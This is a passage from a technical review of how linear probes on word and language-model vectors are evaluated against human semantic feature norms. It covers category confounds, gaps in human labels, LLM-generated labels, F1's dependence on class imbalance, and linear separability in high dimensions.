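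Gajbhiye and Espinosa-Anke (2022), in *Modelling Commonsense Properties using Pre-Trained Bi-Encoders*, tested how well a classifier can do by relying only on similarity between objects. They used the McRae objects that Forbes and colleagues had relabelled for 50 properties. One test question is whether people eat peaches in summer, and the training data include the facts that people eat apples, bananas, oranges and pears in summer. They gave each test object the label of the training object with the most similar vector, which produced an F1 of 0.69 with GloVe and 0.71 with word2vec. The fine-tuned BERT of Forbes and colleagues had scored 0.74 and their human expert 0.67, so copying labels nearly matches what had looked like human-level performance.

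Copying the label of the nearest training object uses finer information than a broad category such as food, since the nearest neighbour of "tangerine" is probably another citrus fruit. When Gajbhiye and Espinosa-Anke used the majority label of the three nearest objects instead, F1 fell to between 0.51 and 0.56. The method seems to depend on having one very similar object in the training set.

When a fine-tuned BERT was tested on properties absent from its training data, its F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.31, close to the 0.30 obtained by always answering "yes". This split prevents copying, but it tests a different ability, because the model has to work out from a property's name which objects have it. A linear probe cannot be tested this way, since it has no weights for an attribute without training labels. The drop is therefore weak evidence about what vectors encode.

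### Classifiers against nearest neighbours

Sommerauer and Fokkens designed their 2018 study of word2vec vectors to address this question. They reasoned that if all the objects with an attribute are similar, both a trained classifier and a plain measure of similarity will find them. If only the classifier succeeds, the vectors probably contain information specific to the attribute. If both fail, the vectors may not capture the attribute.

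Sommerauer and Fokkens measure similarity to the centroid, the average of the vectors of all the positives except the word being tested. They classify the n words closest to the centroid as positives and all others as negatives. They tried values of n from 100 to 1,000 and reported the best result.

They also needed better negatives, because participants in the CSLB norms had left out obvious labels. For example, they had labelled a falcon as a bird but not as an animal. The researchers added labels that existing ones implied, since a bird must be an animal and food almost certainly has no wheels. They checked the resulting lists by hand, then asked crowd workers about more words, many of them chosen because they were close to the positives. For *has wheels*, they looked for words near "car", "sledge" and "ship".

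The table gives F1 on the extended lists. The last column is the score for answering "yes" to every word, calculated from the published counts of positives and negatives.

| Attribute | Nearest neighbours | Logistic regression | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *is used in cooking* | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| *has wheels* | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| *is dangerous* | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| *made of wood* | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
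| *is black* | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| *is red* | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| *is yellow* | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Sommerauer and Fokkens had predicted that classifiers would learn *is dangerous* and *is used in cooking*, which affect how things interact with the world, but not colours or *made of wood*. The high scores for *made of wood* and *is black* contradicted this prediction. They attribute both scores to biased lists of examples. Many of the negative examples for *made of wood* were animals and foods, so a classifier could succeed by separating these from everything else. Many of the positive examples for *is black* were animals.

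The last column weakens the other results too. The list for *is dangerous* has 177 positives and only 104 negatives, so always answering "yes" scores 0.77, well above the nearest neighbours' 0.58. Comparing the classifier's 0.88 with 0.58 therefore makes it look better than it is. Logistic regression closes about half of the gap between the always-"yes" score and a perfect 1 for *is dangerous*, and about a sixth of it for *is red*. The order is as predicted, but a small neural network scored up to 0.64 on *is yellow*, which closes nearly 40% of the gap. With only 24 yellow things in the list, that score is too little evidence to show that word2vec encodes yellow, but it weakens the conclusion that colours are missing.

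The comparison is also limited because a centroid is a single point. The positives for *is used in cooking* include foods and utensils, and no single point is close to both. A classifier that recognised these two categories separately would beat the nearest neighbours by a wide margin without any information about cooking. The comparison can therefore rule out that the classifier relies on one category, but not that it relies on several.

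To reduce the bias, Sommerauer and Fokkens repeated the test using only words that crowd workers had judged. These lists are smaller, but their negatives are more varied and often resemble the positives.

| Attribute | Neighbours, all words | Neighbours, crowd only | Regression, all words | Regression, crowd only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *is dangerous* | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| *does kill* | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
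| *is found in seas* | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The classifier lost only one to three points, so easy negatives do not explain most of its success on these three attributes. There were too few crowd judgments to repeat the test for the colours or for *made of wood*, where the bias was most obvious.

Some individual answers are better evidence than the averages that the classifiers detect attributes. The classifiers labelled the rhinoceros as dangerous but not the giraffe or the zebra, and the unicycle as having wheels but not the sled. A probe that detected only whether something was an animal or a vehicle could not make these distinctions. However, Sommerauer and Fokkens picked the examples after seeing the results.

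Their test of ambiguous words suggests the opposite. They trained classifiers for *is food* and *is an animal* on words with one clear meaning, then tested them on words such as "chicken", "rabbit" and "turkey", which name both an animal and a food. They expected the classifiers to find traces of both meanings in each vector, but the classifiers found only the dominant meaning of each word. Logistic regression scored 0.88 on *is an animal* but only 0.36 on *is food*. Foods and animals were separate groups in the training data, so a classifier could learn "food" as little more than "not an animal", a rule that fails for words like "chicken".

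### Scores and categories across newer models

Categories also help explain which attributes are easy for newer models. Oneata and colleagues computed the share of each attribute's positive examples that fall in a single broad category, such as food or animal, and correlated this share with the probes' scores across 278 attributes. The correlation was 0.54 for Gemma, 0.56 for GloVe and 0.59 for the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. Most other trained models were in or near this range, and the correlation for the untrained image encoder was 0.34.

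A correlation of 0.54 to 0.59 accounts for about a third of the variation between attributes. The correlation is about the same for strong and weak models, so Gemma does not seem to outperform GloVe by relying more on categories. The result for the untrained encoder suggests that attributes confined to one category are easier to predict from almost any input that preserves some similarity between objects.

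The share is the recall of guessing by category (s in the formula above), although Oneata and colleagues describe it as a guide to precision. If everything that eats grass is an animal, s is 1, but guessing that every animal eats grass would have low precision because most animals don't. Correlating scores with the F1 of guessing by category would be more informative.

Sommerauer and Fokkens had found a similar pattern in word2vec. Classifiers did better on attributes whose positive examples were more alike, with a rank correlation of 0.52 for logistic regression and 0.72 for nearest neighbours. Neither study proves that probes use the shortcut. Vectors might encode having legs more consistently across animals alone than across animals, tables and trousers, which would produce the same correlation.

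### Separating the attribute from the category

The most direct check is to train the same kind of classifier on the category alone, replacing each object's vector with a label such as "animal" or "tool". In the invented example, this baseline scores 0.75 on *has a tail*. A probe on GloVe vectors that scored 0.90 would therefore be using information beyond the category, while a score of 0.76 might come from the category alone.

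The baseline needs a suitable cut-off. If only 40 of the 100 animals had tails, a logistic regression would give every animal a probability of 0.4, answer "no" for all of them and score 0, although answering "yes" for all of them would score 0.57. The baseline's categories also need a suitable level of detail, since labels such as "bird" and "frog" predict tails better than "animal" does. No level is obviously right, so it makes sense to report results for more than one.

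A second design takes all the negatives from the same category as the positives. A probe for *has a tail* would be given only animals, some with tails and some without, so it couldn't succeed just by detecting animals. (Minimal-pair sentences apply the same idea to a model's answers.) F1 is misleading here, because if 60 of 100 animals have tails, answering "yes" for all of them gives 0.75. A better score is the chance that the probe ranks a random animal with a tail above a random one without, which is 0.5 for guessing.

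In *Semantic projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) made within-category comparisons of this kind with GloVe. They built a size scale by subtracting the vectors for words such as "small" from those for words such as "large", then ordered animals by their positions along it. They did the same with other scales and with categories such as clothing, cities and sports, testing 52 combinations of category and scale. Correlations with human ratings ranged from −0.15, for cities ordered by cost, to 0.94, for first names ordered by gender, with a median of 0.47.

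The results did not depend only on extreme cases such as whales and mice. In the 31 combinations with statistically significant results, removing the ten most extreme items lowered the median correlation from 0.62 to 0.50, and agreement among the human raters fell by a similar amount. Static vectors therefore contain some information beyond an object's broad category, although finer groups such as fish and insects could still explain part of the remaining correlation.

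Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, found much less within-category structure using overall similarity instead of separate scales. They grouped 1,049 items by their vectors in more than 40 language models and compared the groups with 34 human categories. Agreement averaged about 0.45 for the models' input vectors and 0.55 at their best layer, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But for most models, an item's similarity to its category correlated below 0.2 with people's ratings of how typical it is, for example how typical a robin or a bat is as a bird. Category is therefore easy to read from these vectors, so a classifier could rely on it instead of the attribute. The weak typicality results are less relevant, because an attribute can have its own direction in the vectors and still have little effect on overall similarity.

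Researchers can also shuffle labels within each category. They would reassign the 60 "has a tail" labels at random among the 100 animals and retrain the probe. It could still learn that animals tend to have tails, but not which ones do. A higher score with the real labels would be evidence that the probe detects more than the category. Grand and colleagues tested significance this way, with 10,000 shuffles for each combination.

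For probes, the shuffled-label score can be too low to serve as the only baseline. A probe that fits the noise in the shuffled labels might label a random 60 of the animals "yes", which gives an F1 of about 0.60, while the category rule gives 0.75. A probe that scores 0.72 on the real labels would then look successful despite doing worse than the category rule. Shuffling is therefore safer alongside the category-only baseline than in place of it.

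*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) used probes to predict which shape a language model had learned to associate with each noun, with shuffled labels as a control for merely recognising the noun. Accuracy reached 99.2% for nouns the model had trained on, but the model was at chance at extending the pattern to new nouns. A probe can thus recover an association almost perfectly even though the model has learned no general rule behind it, which is another reason to want stricter tests.

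### Holding out whole categories

Holding out a whole category tests whether the model represents an attribute the same way across categories. A probe for *is dangerous* could be trained on weapons, drugs and tools, then tested on animals. If it ranked tigers above zebras, it could not be relying on tigers' similarity to other dangerous animals, because the training data would contain no animals. This test is impossible for *has a tail* in the invented example, because holding out the animals would leave no positives to train on.

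Failure on the new category would be harder to interpret. The vectors might encode the danger of a tiger and the danger of bleach in different ways that are both useful to the model. The new category might also have a different share of positives, which would make the cut-off unsuitable even if the probe ranks the objects well.

Bhatia and Richie came close to this design by holding out categories such as birds and fruits, but they fine-tuned BERT, and its training data paired the attributes with many other objects. Studies of frozen vectors and semantic norms have mostly used random splits, so the closest recent evidence comes from other tasks.

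*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested whether probes that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences work on kinds of error they were not trained on. Excluding results for familiar kinds of error lowered the share of successful probes by only 2 to 4 percentage points on average, depending on which part of the sentence the probes used. Accuracy was still 7% to 14% higher on average when a probe was trained and tested on the same kind of error. If object attributes behave similarly, probes would keep much of their accuracy on new categories, and random splits would overstate that accuracy somewhat, but grammaticality may well be a more uniform property than danger.

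Researchers studying vision models have also held out combinations of concepts from training. For objects, this would mean training a probe on red fruit and wooden furniture, then testing it on red furniture. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) reports that probes did better on new combinations when a model's vectors were closer to a sum of separate parts, one per concept. Accuracy on new combinations may therefore indicate how separately a model represents an object's colour and its category.

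Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why ordinary test scores are a poor substitute for tests under new conditions. They prove that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth quantity from enough random features. In their simulation, about 100 random features were enough for near-perfect scores on test points from the same range as the training data. Outside that range, random features did worse than trained ones unless the number of random features was very large. If a probe fails under new conditions, there is therefore reason to doubt that the model encodes the quantity in a general form, though success would not prove that it does.

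### Inferring an attribute from a category

All these designs are open to a serious objection because they treat the category as a nuisance. Having feathers, a beak and wings is a large part of what makes something a bird. Someone who hears that a hoopoe is a bird will conclude that it has a beak, and most people would count this as knowing something about hoopoes. A probe that predicts *has a beak* from information about birds might therefore be detecting legitimate knowledge.

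Language models do infer an object's properties from its category. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) tested this with an invented property, which the models could not have read about. Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters were told, for example, that birds are "daxable" and asked whether robins are too. Between 79% and 90% of the answers matched category membership, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were also more likely to say yes when the two things were similar, much as people extend a property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins. Category and similarity were also entangled inside the models, so it may not be possible to separate them cleanly.

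Removing what attributes have in common can also destroy information. People tend to rate soft things as kind and strong things as big. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) found similar overlaps among 28 scales in the input vectors of language models. Transforming the vectors to make their main directions uncorrelated lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. Changing a word's vector along one scale also shifted the model's answers on related scales, and Kozlowski and Boutyline later found the same in hidden layers. A strict control for category might likewise remove part of what a model encodes about an attribute.

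The objection is right about inference in general, but in a probing experiment it matters whether the model or the probe makes the inference. The vector may encode only that a hoopoe is a bird, while the probe learns from its training labels that birds have beaks. A model with no information about beaks would then pass the test equally well. Rodriguez and colleagues avoided this problem because their models had to answer the question themselves.

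The two explanations predict different results for objects that are exceptions to their category. A probe that relies on the category will predict that a kangaroo has four legs, as the probe on Gemma's vectors did. Correcting this error requires information about the kangaroo itself. However, the norms are poorly suited to testing exceptions, because a 0 for *has a tail* does not show that the animal has no tail.

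## Are the human labels complete enough to score against?

The norms contain obvious gaps. Oneata and colleagues point out that the McRae norms list teeth for a tiger but not for a cat, and CSLB lists a falcon as a bird but not as an animal. Participants wrote down what came to mind, not everything they knew, and teeth come to mind sooner for a tiger. Of the 30 people who described a turtle for Devereux and colleagues, only two wrote that it has a head and three that it eats.

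People attribute far more properties to objects when asked directly than when asked to list them. Most participants list *has a long neck* for giraffes and swans and for little else, but when Suresh and colleagues asked about other objects, most people agreed that ducks, beer bottles and cellos have long necks too. Recruiting more participants does not solve the problem. Antal and de Almeida collected answers from 100 people per object, but each person gave only the first three one-word attributes that came to mind. Their norms should measure more precisely what people think of first, rather than what is true of the object.

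### What missing labels do to F1

Suppose 30 objects in a set have tails, but participants listed a tail for only 15 of them. A probe marks 28 objects as having tails and is right about 24. If participants listed a tail for half of those 24, the other 12 correct answers are scored as false positives.

| Labels | True positives | False alarms | Misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 24 | 4 | 6 | 0.83 |
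| Half missing | 12 | 16 | 3 | 0.56 |

Even a perfect probe would lose points. If participants listed a share c of the true positives, a probe that found every tail and nothing else would have a precision of c and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2c / (1 + c)

With half the labels missing, a correct probe can score at most 0.67. The gaps also harm training, because the 15 unlisted objects are treated as examples of things without tails.

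Lucy and Gauthier thought such omissions may have led them to underestimate word vectors for every type of attribute. That is probably true on average, but omissions can also raise a score. If people tend to write *is an animal* for mammals but not for birds, a probe can learn this habit from its training labels and be marked correct for classifying the falcon as not an animal. Its score would then partly measure how well the vectors predict what people mention.

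### Why GloVe and word2vec fail on the same attributes

Lucy and Gauthier could not tell whether the correlation of 0.83 between their GloVe and word2vec scores came from a shared weakness of learning from text or from incomplete labels, because either would make the same attributes fail with both sets of vectors. The agreement was closest among the low scores. Higher scores were more spread out, and many attributes reached 100 with one set of vectors but not with the other.

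The results of Oneata and colleagues make it doubtful that either explanation is enough. Even after the team filled in the missing labels, scores for individual attributes correlated strongly across models, including between language models and image encoders never trained on text. If gaps in text were the main cause, the image encoders should have struggled with different attributes. The correlations were somewhat higher among models of the same kind, so gaps in text may still explain part of the pattern. Some attributes may also be hard to predict from any vectors because they are vague (*different sizes*) or spread over many categories. Faulty labels remain another possible cause, since every model was scored against the same set.

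A more direct test would score the same vectors twice, once with the original labels and once with corrected ones. Sommerauer and Fokkens came close to doing this with word2vec vectors and logistic regression.

| Attribute | F1, original CSLB labels | F1, extended and checked lists |
|---|---|---|
| *has wheels* | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| *is dangerous* | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| *is black* | 0.23 | 0.75 |

The improvement is large, but besides having better labels, the checked lists contain different objects and a far higher share of positives. A higher share of positives raises F1 even if the classifier is no more accurate. A classifier that finds 80% of the positives and wrongly accepts 5% of the negatives would score 0.49 with 20 positives among 600 objects. The same classifier would score 0.87 on the checked list for *is dangerous*, which has 177 positives and 104 negatives.

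### Asking people about every pair

The thorough remedy is to ask people about every combination of object and attribute. The Dutch-language Leuven norms, published in 2008, did this separately for animals and artefacts. After 1,003 participants had listed attributes for 295 animals and artefacts, four raters judged whether each attribute from the animal lists was true of each animal, and did the same for artefacts. This took hundreds of thousands of judgments, according to *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023). The norms still do not record whether a pillow has fur, because the raters did not judge artefacts on attributes from the animal lists.

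Forbes and colleagues reduced the number of attributes so that they could annotate every object-property pair. They kept 514 objects and 50 properties, and collected three annotations for each of the 25,700 pairs. The median property has 60 positives, whereas the average CSLB attribute has fewer than four. Some of the difference comes from choosing general properties such as *expensive* or *squishy*, but whatever the cause, a probe has many more positive examples to learn from.

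A label was kept if at least two of its three annotations agreed. Two of three yes-or-no answers always agree, so this is a majority vote and removes no disputed pairs. The expert scored 0.67 against these labels, below BERT's 0.74, but she may have disagreed with the annotators more often than she misunderstood the objects. Unlike the expert, BERT had trained on the annotators' answers and could pick up their conventions.

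Sommerauer and Fokkens inferred labels from existing ones where they could. This takes little effort, but it doesn't work for colours, because no other label determines whether a thing is yellow. They had crowd workers label the rest, and many of the pairs they sent out were negative in the norms but positive according to at least one of their own methods. This finds omissions efficiently, but it corrects label errors that count against the methods under test and leaves those that count in their favour. A model tested later on the same lists would not have had its own apparent false positives reviewed.

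### Language models as labellers

Oneata and colleagues had GPT-4o judge all 278 attributes for all 1,854 objects, more than 515,000 pairs, for about $128. The prompt gave a short definition of the object and asked whether the attribute was a common trait of it. In a check of ten attributes, GPT-4o said yes to between 94% and 100% of the pairs that people had listed. They report that the number of positives grew, as they had hoped.

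| Attribute | McRae, 541 objects | GPT-4o, 1,854 objects |
|---|---|---|
| *tastes good* | 28 (5%) | 335 (18%) |
| *is dangerous* | 121 (22%) | 299 (16%) |
| *lays eggs* | 39 (7%) | 83 (4%) |

However, the set of objects more than tripled, and only *tastes good* grew faster than the set. The two sets also contain different mixes of food, animals and tools, so the totals do not show how many omissions GPT-4o repaired. Counting only the objects that appear in both sets would show this.

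More seriously, recall against human positives does not measure false positives. A labeller that said yes to everything would have a recall of 100%. If an attribute is true of 50 of the 1,854 objects, a labeller that finds 49 of them and wrongly accepts 2% of the other 1,804 adds 36 false positives, so more than four in ten of its positive labels are wrong.

*Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5* (Suresh, Mukherjee and Rogers, 2023) measured both kinds of error. It compared the answers of FLAN-T5 XXL, an open model from Google, with those of the four raters on the Leuven pairs. The model answered yes for 76% of the pairs that all four raters had accepted and for 10% of the others. Some of its answers were clearly wrong, such as that a horse does not have eyes. In other cases the human labels were wrong, such as the one indicating that a dog cannot become dirty. The paper also counts the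 model's correct answer that a rooster does not lay eggs as a failure.

The 2025 norms called NOVA, which cover 786 objects and about 8,200 attributes, come with a more careful validation. Suresh and colleagues first had 556 people judge 10,545 randomly drawn pairs, with at least five judgments for each pair. They then compared several models with these judgments, using a standard measure of how well a labeller separates true pairs from false ones:

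d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so guessing gives a d′ of 0. FLAN-T5 had reached a d′ of 2.11 on the Leuven pairs. For NOVA, FLAN-T5 answered first and GPT-4o rechecked every "yes" answer, which raised d′ above 3.

That is a good result, but over millions of pairs it still leaves room for many mistakes. A d′ of 3 is compatible with 83% hits and 2% false alarms, and at that rate about 6 million false pairs would yield some 120,000 wrong labels. FLAN-T5 labeled 534,010 pairs true, or 679 per object. The finished norms have about 700 attributes per object, including the 20 or so that people had listed, so GPT-4o rejected very few pairs in the second check, unless 534,010 is the number that remained after it.

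There is independent evidence that most of the added labels are informative. Suresh and colleagues chose 1,424 sets of three objects for which NOVA and the human-only lists gave opposite answers about which of two objects was more like the third. For example, an accordion is closer to a flute than to a geyser in NOVA, but closer to the geyser in the human-only lists. The judgments of 31 participants agreed with NOVA in 86% of cases. But scattered errors largely cancel out in these comparisons because similarity depends on hundreds of attributes, and they don't cancel out for a probe trained on one attribute.

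Using a language model as labeller also risks circularity, because if GPT-4o shares a false association with the models under test, a probe that reproduces it is marked correct. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) found that when 21 language models listed properties of abstract concepts, their lists correlated poorly with people's lists and well with one another's, and larger models did no better. If models share mistakes to this extent, having one model recheck another is a weaker safeguard than it appears. However, the models did reasonably well at rating concepts, which is closer to what a labeller does. Image encoders also scored about as well as language models against GPT-4o's labels, so any advantage these labels give text models is probably modest.

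A labeller may also judge an object by its category. If GPT-4o accepts *tastes good* for nearly every food, the labels become more uniform within the category, and a probe that detects only whether something is food will score higher than it would against people's judgments. The best check would be for people to judge a random sample of the added positives, with extra attention to exceptions such as foods that few people like.

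### Attributes that are true only sometimes

Filling in the table assumes that each cell has a right answer. For NOVA, people disagreed about roughly 40% of the pairs they judged, and Suresh and colleagues scored the models only on the 6,122 pairs on which everyone agreed. This was sensible, since any answer to a disputed pair agrees with somebody, but the published accuracy therefore applies only to the easier pairs.

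Some disagreement comes from how researchers word the question. NOVA's annotators were instructed to accept anything that is sometimes true, such as *brown* for a dog. Oneata and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether an attribute was a common trait, and their software converted its occasional "sometimes" replies into a yes or a no. Sommerauer and Fokkens offered crowd workers four answers: yes, mostly, possibly and no. They counted "yes" and "mostly" as positives and "no" as a negative. They left out the "possibly" cases, such as a pink bikini or a metal plate, along with pairs that remained in dispute. This makes their lists cleaner, but a probe scored on them is never tested on the borderline cases.

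The threshold for counting a label as true can matter as much as who does the labelling. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* counts a Leuven pair as true if at least one of the four raters accepted it, while the main analysis of FLAN-T5 required all four. For animals, FLAN-T5's hit rate was 48% under the one-rater rule and 70% under the four-rater rule, though the model's answers were the same.

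Researchers could avoid thresholds by using graded labels, but the number of people who list an attribute is a poor grade. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) turns McRae's counts into scores for pairs of opposites such as *cool* and *warm*:

q = (n_cool + ε) / (n_cool + n_warm + ε)

Here n is the number of participants who listed each word for the object, and ε is a small constant. Most of the human scores fall near 0 or 1, while scores computed from language models are much more continuous. The formula partly explains this, because if nobody lists *warm* for a cucumber, q is 1 whether five people or 25 list *cool*.

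The share of people who say yes when asked directly would be a better grade. A probe could learn to predict that share with a linear regression, as Oneata and colleagues did for Binder's ratings. An intermediate prediction for whether a corkscrew is dangerous would then count as correct. Language models might be able to supply such grades too. *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print* reports that GPT-4o's ratings of how familiar words are correlate with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.87, about as well as human datasets correlate with one another. But familiarity is an easy case, because a model trained on text has direct evidence of how often people use a word.

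### Norms from English speakers

Even a complete table would be complete only for a particular group of people. The CSLB participants were native speakers of British English aged 18 to 40, and Devereux and colleagues dropped McRae objects that Britons would not know, including cougar, caribou and tomahawk. Antal and de Almeida had 100 participants, 98 of whom lived in the United States. The Leuven norms include local attributes, such as *is found in Belgium* and being sold at Gamma, a hardware chain. FLAN-T5's output for these was often "no" where the Belgian raters had said yes, and each "no" counted as a miss.

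Norms also exist in German, Italian, Spanish, Chinese, Portuguese and Finnish, among other languages, but researchers who compare languages may still start from English. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* took its attributes from English norms and translated them by machine, leaving out Bashkir, Breton and Sakha for lack of resources. The translated attributes are still the ones English speakers thought worth mentioning. Oneata and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusions to English attributes of objects with English names.

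## How few positives and leave-one-out testing distort the score

Even with complete labels, two equally good probes can get very different fit scores if one probe's attribute has five positives and the other's has 300. Leave-one-out testing adds its own bias, and longer vectors make it easier for a probe to fit its training labels by chance.

### F1 depends on the share of positives

F1 depends on the imbalance between positives and negatives, contrary to what Da and Kasai assumed. Adding negatives leaves recall unchanged, because recall involves only the positives, but it lowers precision, because each added negative may be a false positive.

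Let a be the probe's hit rate (the share of positives it finds, which is the same as recall), f its false-alarm rate (the share of negatives it wrongly accepts) and p the share of positives among all objects. The formula in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) then simplifies to

F1 = 2ap / (ap + p + f(1 − p))

The table applies it to a probe that finds 90% of the positives and wrongly accepts 5% of the negatives among 597 objects. The counts are averages, so they may not be whole numbers.

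| Positives | Hits | False alarms | F1 | F1 minus chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 29.6 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 29.3 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 60 | 54 | 26.9 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 300 | 270 | 14.9 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) proves that F1 falls as positives become rarer if the true and false positive rates stay the same. Subtracting the chance score, as Oneata and colleagues do, does not solve the problem. It lowers the score by half a point for the most common attribute and by almost nothing for the rarest, so the same probe looks best on the attribute with 60 positives.

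In real probes, both rates can change when positives are rare. A logistic regression given only five positives predicts "yes" less often, so it produces fewer false positives but misses more positives. Its F1 may be higher than 0.23, but a low score could still come from the attribute's rarity, the vectors or both.

When Da and Kasai compare GloVe with BERT on one attribute, both models face the same positives, so the imbalance favours neither, but it does affect how large the difference looks. If better vectors halved the false-alarm rate in the table to 2.5%, F1 would rise by 14 points for the attribute with five positives and by about one point for the attribute with 300. It is therefore hard to tell from the 37-point gap between the medians how many more answers BERT gets right. Comparisons between types of attribute are even less reliable. If taxonomic attributes such as *is an animal*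 tend to have more positives than visual ones, some of their lead comes from the way F1 is calculated.

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, examined which common measures stay the same when the shares of the classes change. Apart from close variants, only macro recall does, which is the average of the recall for each class. With two classes, it is also known as balanced accuracy:

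balanced accuracy = (a + 1 − f) / 2

This gives 0.925 in every row of the table. But at five positives, 87% of the objects that this probe marks as having the attribute do not have it, which balanced accuracy does not show. Balanced accuracy is better for comparing attributes, but precision matters more when using the probe to fill in missing labels. Opitz recommends reporting more than one measure, including the recall for each class, so that readers can estimate precision for a different share of positives.

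Another option is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive above a random negative. It does not depend on the share of positives or on the cut-off for answering "yes".

### Scores from five positives

With only five positives, F1 can take few values near the top of the scale.

| Positives found | No false alarms | One false alarm | Two false alarms |
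|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

One miss lowers a perfect score to 0.89, and two lower it to 0.75. No score between 0.91 and 1 is possible. For an attribute with 100 positives, one miss would lower the score only to 0.995.

Counts of perfect scores therefore favour rare attributes. Suppose a probe finds each positive with probability 0.9 and never raises a false alarm. It would score 1.00 on 59% of attributes with five positives, 28% of those with 12 and 0.2% of those with 60, although it is equally good at all of them.

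Da and Kasai give examples of attributes that BERT's vectors fit perfectly and attributes that the vectors fit less well. The first group includes *is a crustacean*, *is a cat*, *has pollen* and *has a crew*, which apply to few objects. The second includes *is rigid*, *does hang*, *is a vessel* and *is an ingredient*, which apply to many more. Da and Kasai explain the difference mainly by what people write about, but the number of positives could account for much of it. It could also account for much of the difference in Lucy and Gauthier's results, where many attributes scored 100 with one set of vectors and lower with the other. When an attribute has only five positives, one different answer is enough to produce such a gap.

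A perfect score on five positives is also weak evidence about new objects. A probe that finds only 48% of positives in the long run would still find all five about one time in 40, so the 95% interval for the hit rate runs from 48% to 100%. With 60 hits out of 60, it would run from 94% to 100%. (Both figures treat the positives as independent, which is generous when several of them are birds.)

A median across attributes doesn't remove this noise, because it gives an attribute with five positives as much weight as one with 60. Most CSLB attributes have fewer than five positives, and Da and Kasai's medians may include some of these. For BERT, the medians were 83.3 for visual attributes and 80.0 for other perceptual ones. In the table, five hits with two false alarms give 0.83, and four hits with one false alarm give 0.80, though larger counts can also give these scores. When one answer can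 move a score by ten points, a three-point difference between medians is weak evidence of a real difference.

### Separating any set of labels

A set of labels is linearly separable if some weighted sum of the vector's entries puts all the positives on one side of a cut-off and all the negatives on the other. In two dimensions, the boundary is a line. A line can separate any labelling of three points that don't lie in a row. For four points at the corners of a square, it can separate 14 of the 16 possible labellings, all except the two where opposite corners have the same label and neighbouring corners have different ones.

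In more dimensions, the boundary is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a line or a flat surface. The information theorist Thomas Cover published a formula for the general case in 1965, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. For n points in N dimensions, the share of labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

share = [ C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, N−1) ] / 2^(n−1)

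Here C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n − 1. The formula assumes the points are in general position, meaning any N or fewer of them are linearly independent.

The share equals the chance of getting at most N − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For 597 objects and 300-entry GloVe vectors, this is the chance of at most 299 heads in 596 tosses, about 55%. The constant b in the probe acts as one more dimension, which raises the share to 58%. For the 1,024 entries of BERT-large, the share is 100%, because 596 tosses always give at most 1,023 heads. Reproducing 597 labels means solving 597 equations, and 1,024 adjustable weights are enough to solve them whatever the labels are.

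*The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) describes how, in large datasets, random labels go from almost never separable by a hyperplane to almost always separable as the number of dimensions passes half the number of points. For 597 objects, that threshold is about 299 dimensions, close to GloVe's 300. A hyperplane could separate almost no labellings of these objects in 200 dimensions and almost all of them in 400.

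These shares are averages over all possible labellings, most of which make about half the objects positive. Labels with few positives should be easier to separate. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2017) shows that in high dimensions a hyperplane can typically separate each random point from all the others, even in very large sets. The theorems concern single points, but a hyperplane in 300 dimensions could probably also separate five objects picked at random from 597.

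Word vectors form clusters of similar objects, but in 1,024 dimensions a linear probe can still separate the objects under any labelling if no object's vector is an exact linear combination of the others. A penalty on large weights restrains the probe more than the clustering does, because separating arbitrary labels usually takes large weights.

A perfect score on training objects therefore doesn't show that the vectors encode the attribute. Testing on held-out objects solves that problem, but it doesn't make vectors of different lengths comparable. A longer vector can hold more information about cotton, which raises the held-out score, but it also allows more ways to separate the training objects by chance, which lowers the score. The difference in length could therefore have helped or harmed BERT in Da and Kasai's comparison.

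The same concern applies to Oneata and colleagues' newer probes, each trained on about 1,483 objects without a penalty. Gemma-2B's vectors have more than 2,000 entries, enough to separate those objects under any labelling, while the static vectors have 300. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) notes that data with fewer points than dimensions are always separable. However, the untrained SigLIP encoder scored far lower than the trained one even though their vectors have the same number of entries, so having many entries is not enough to produce a high held-out score.

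### How leave-one-out testing lowers scores

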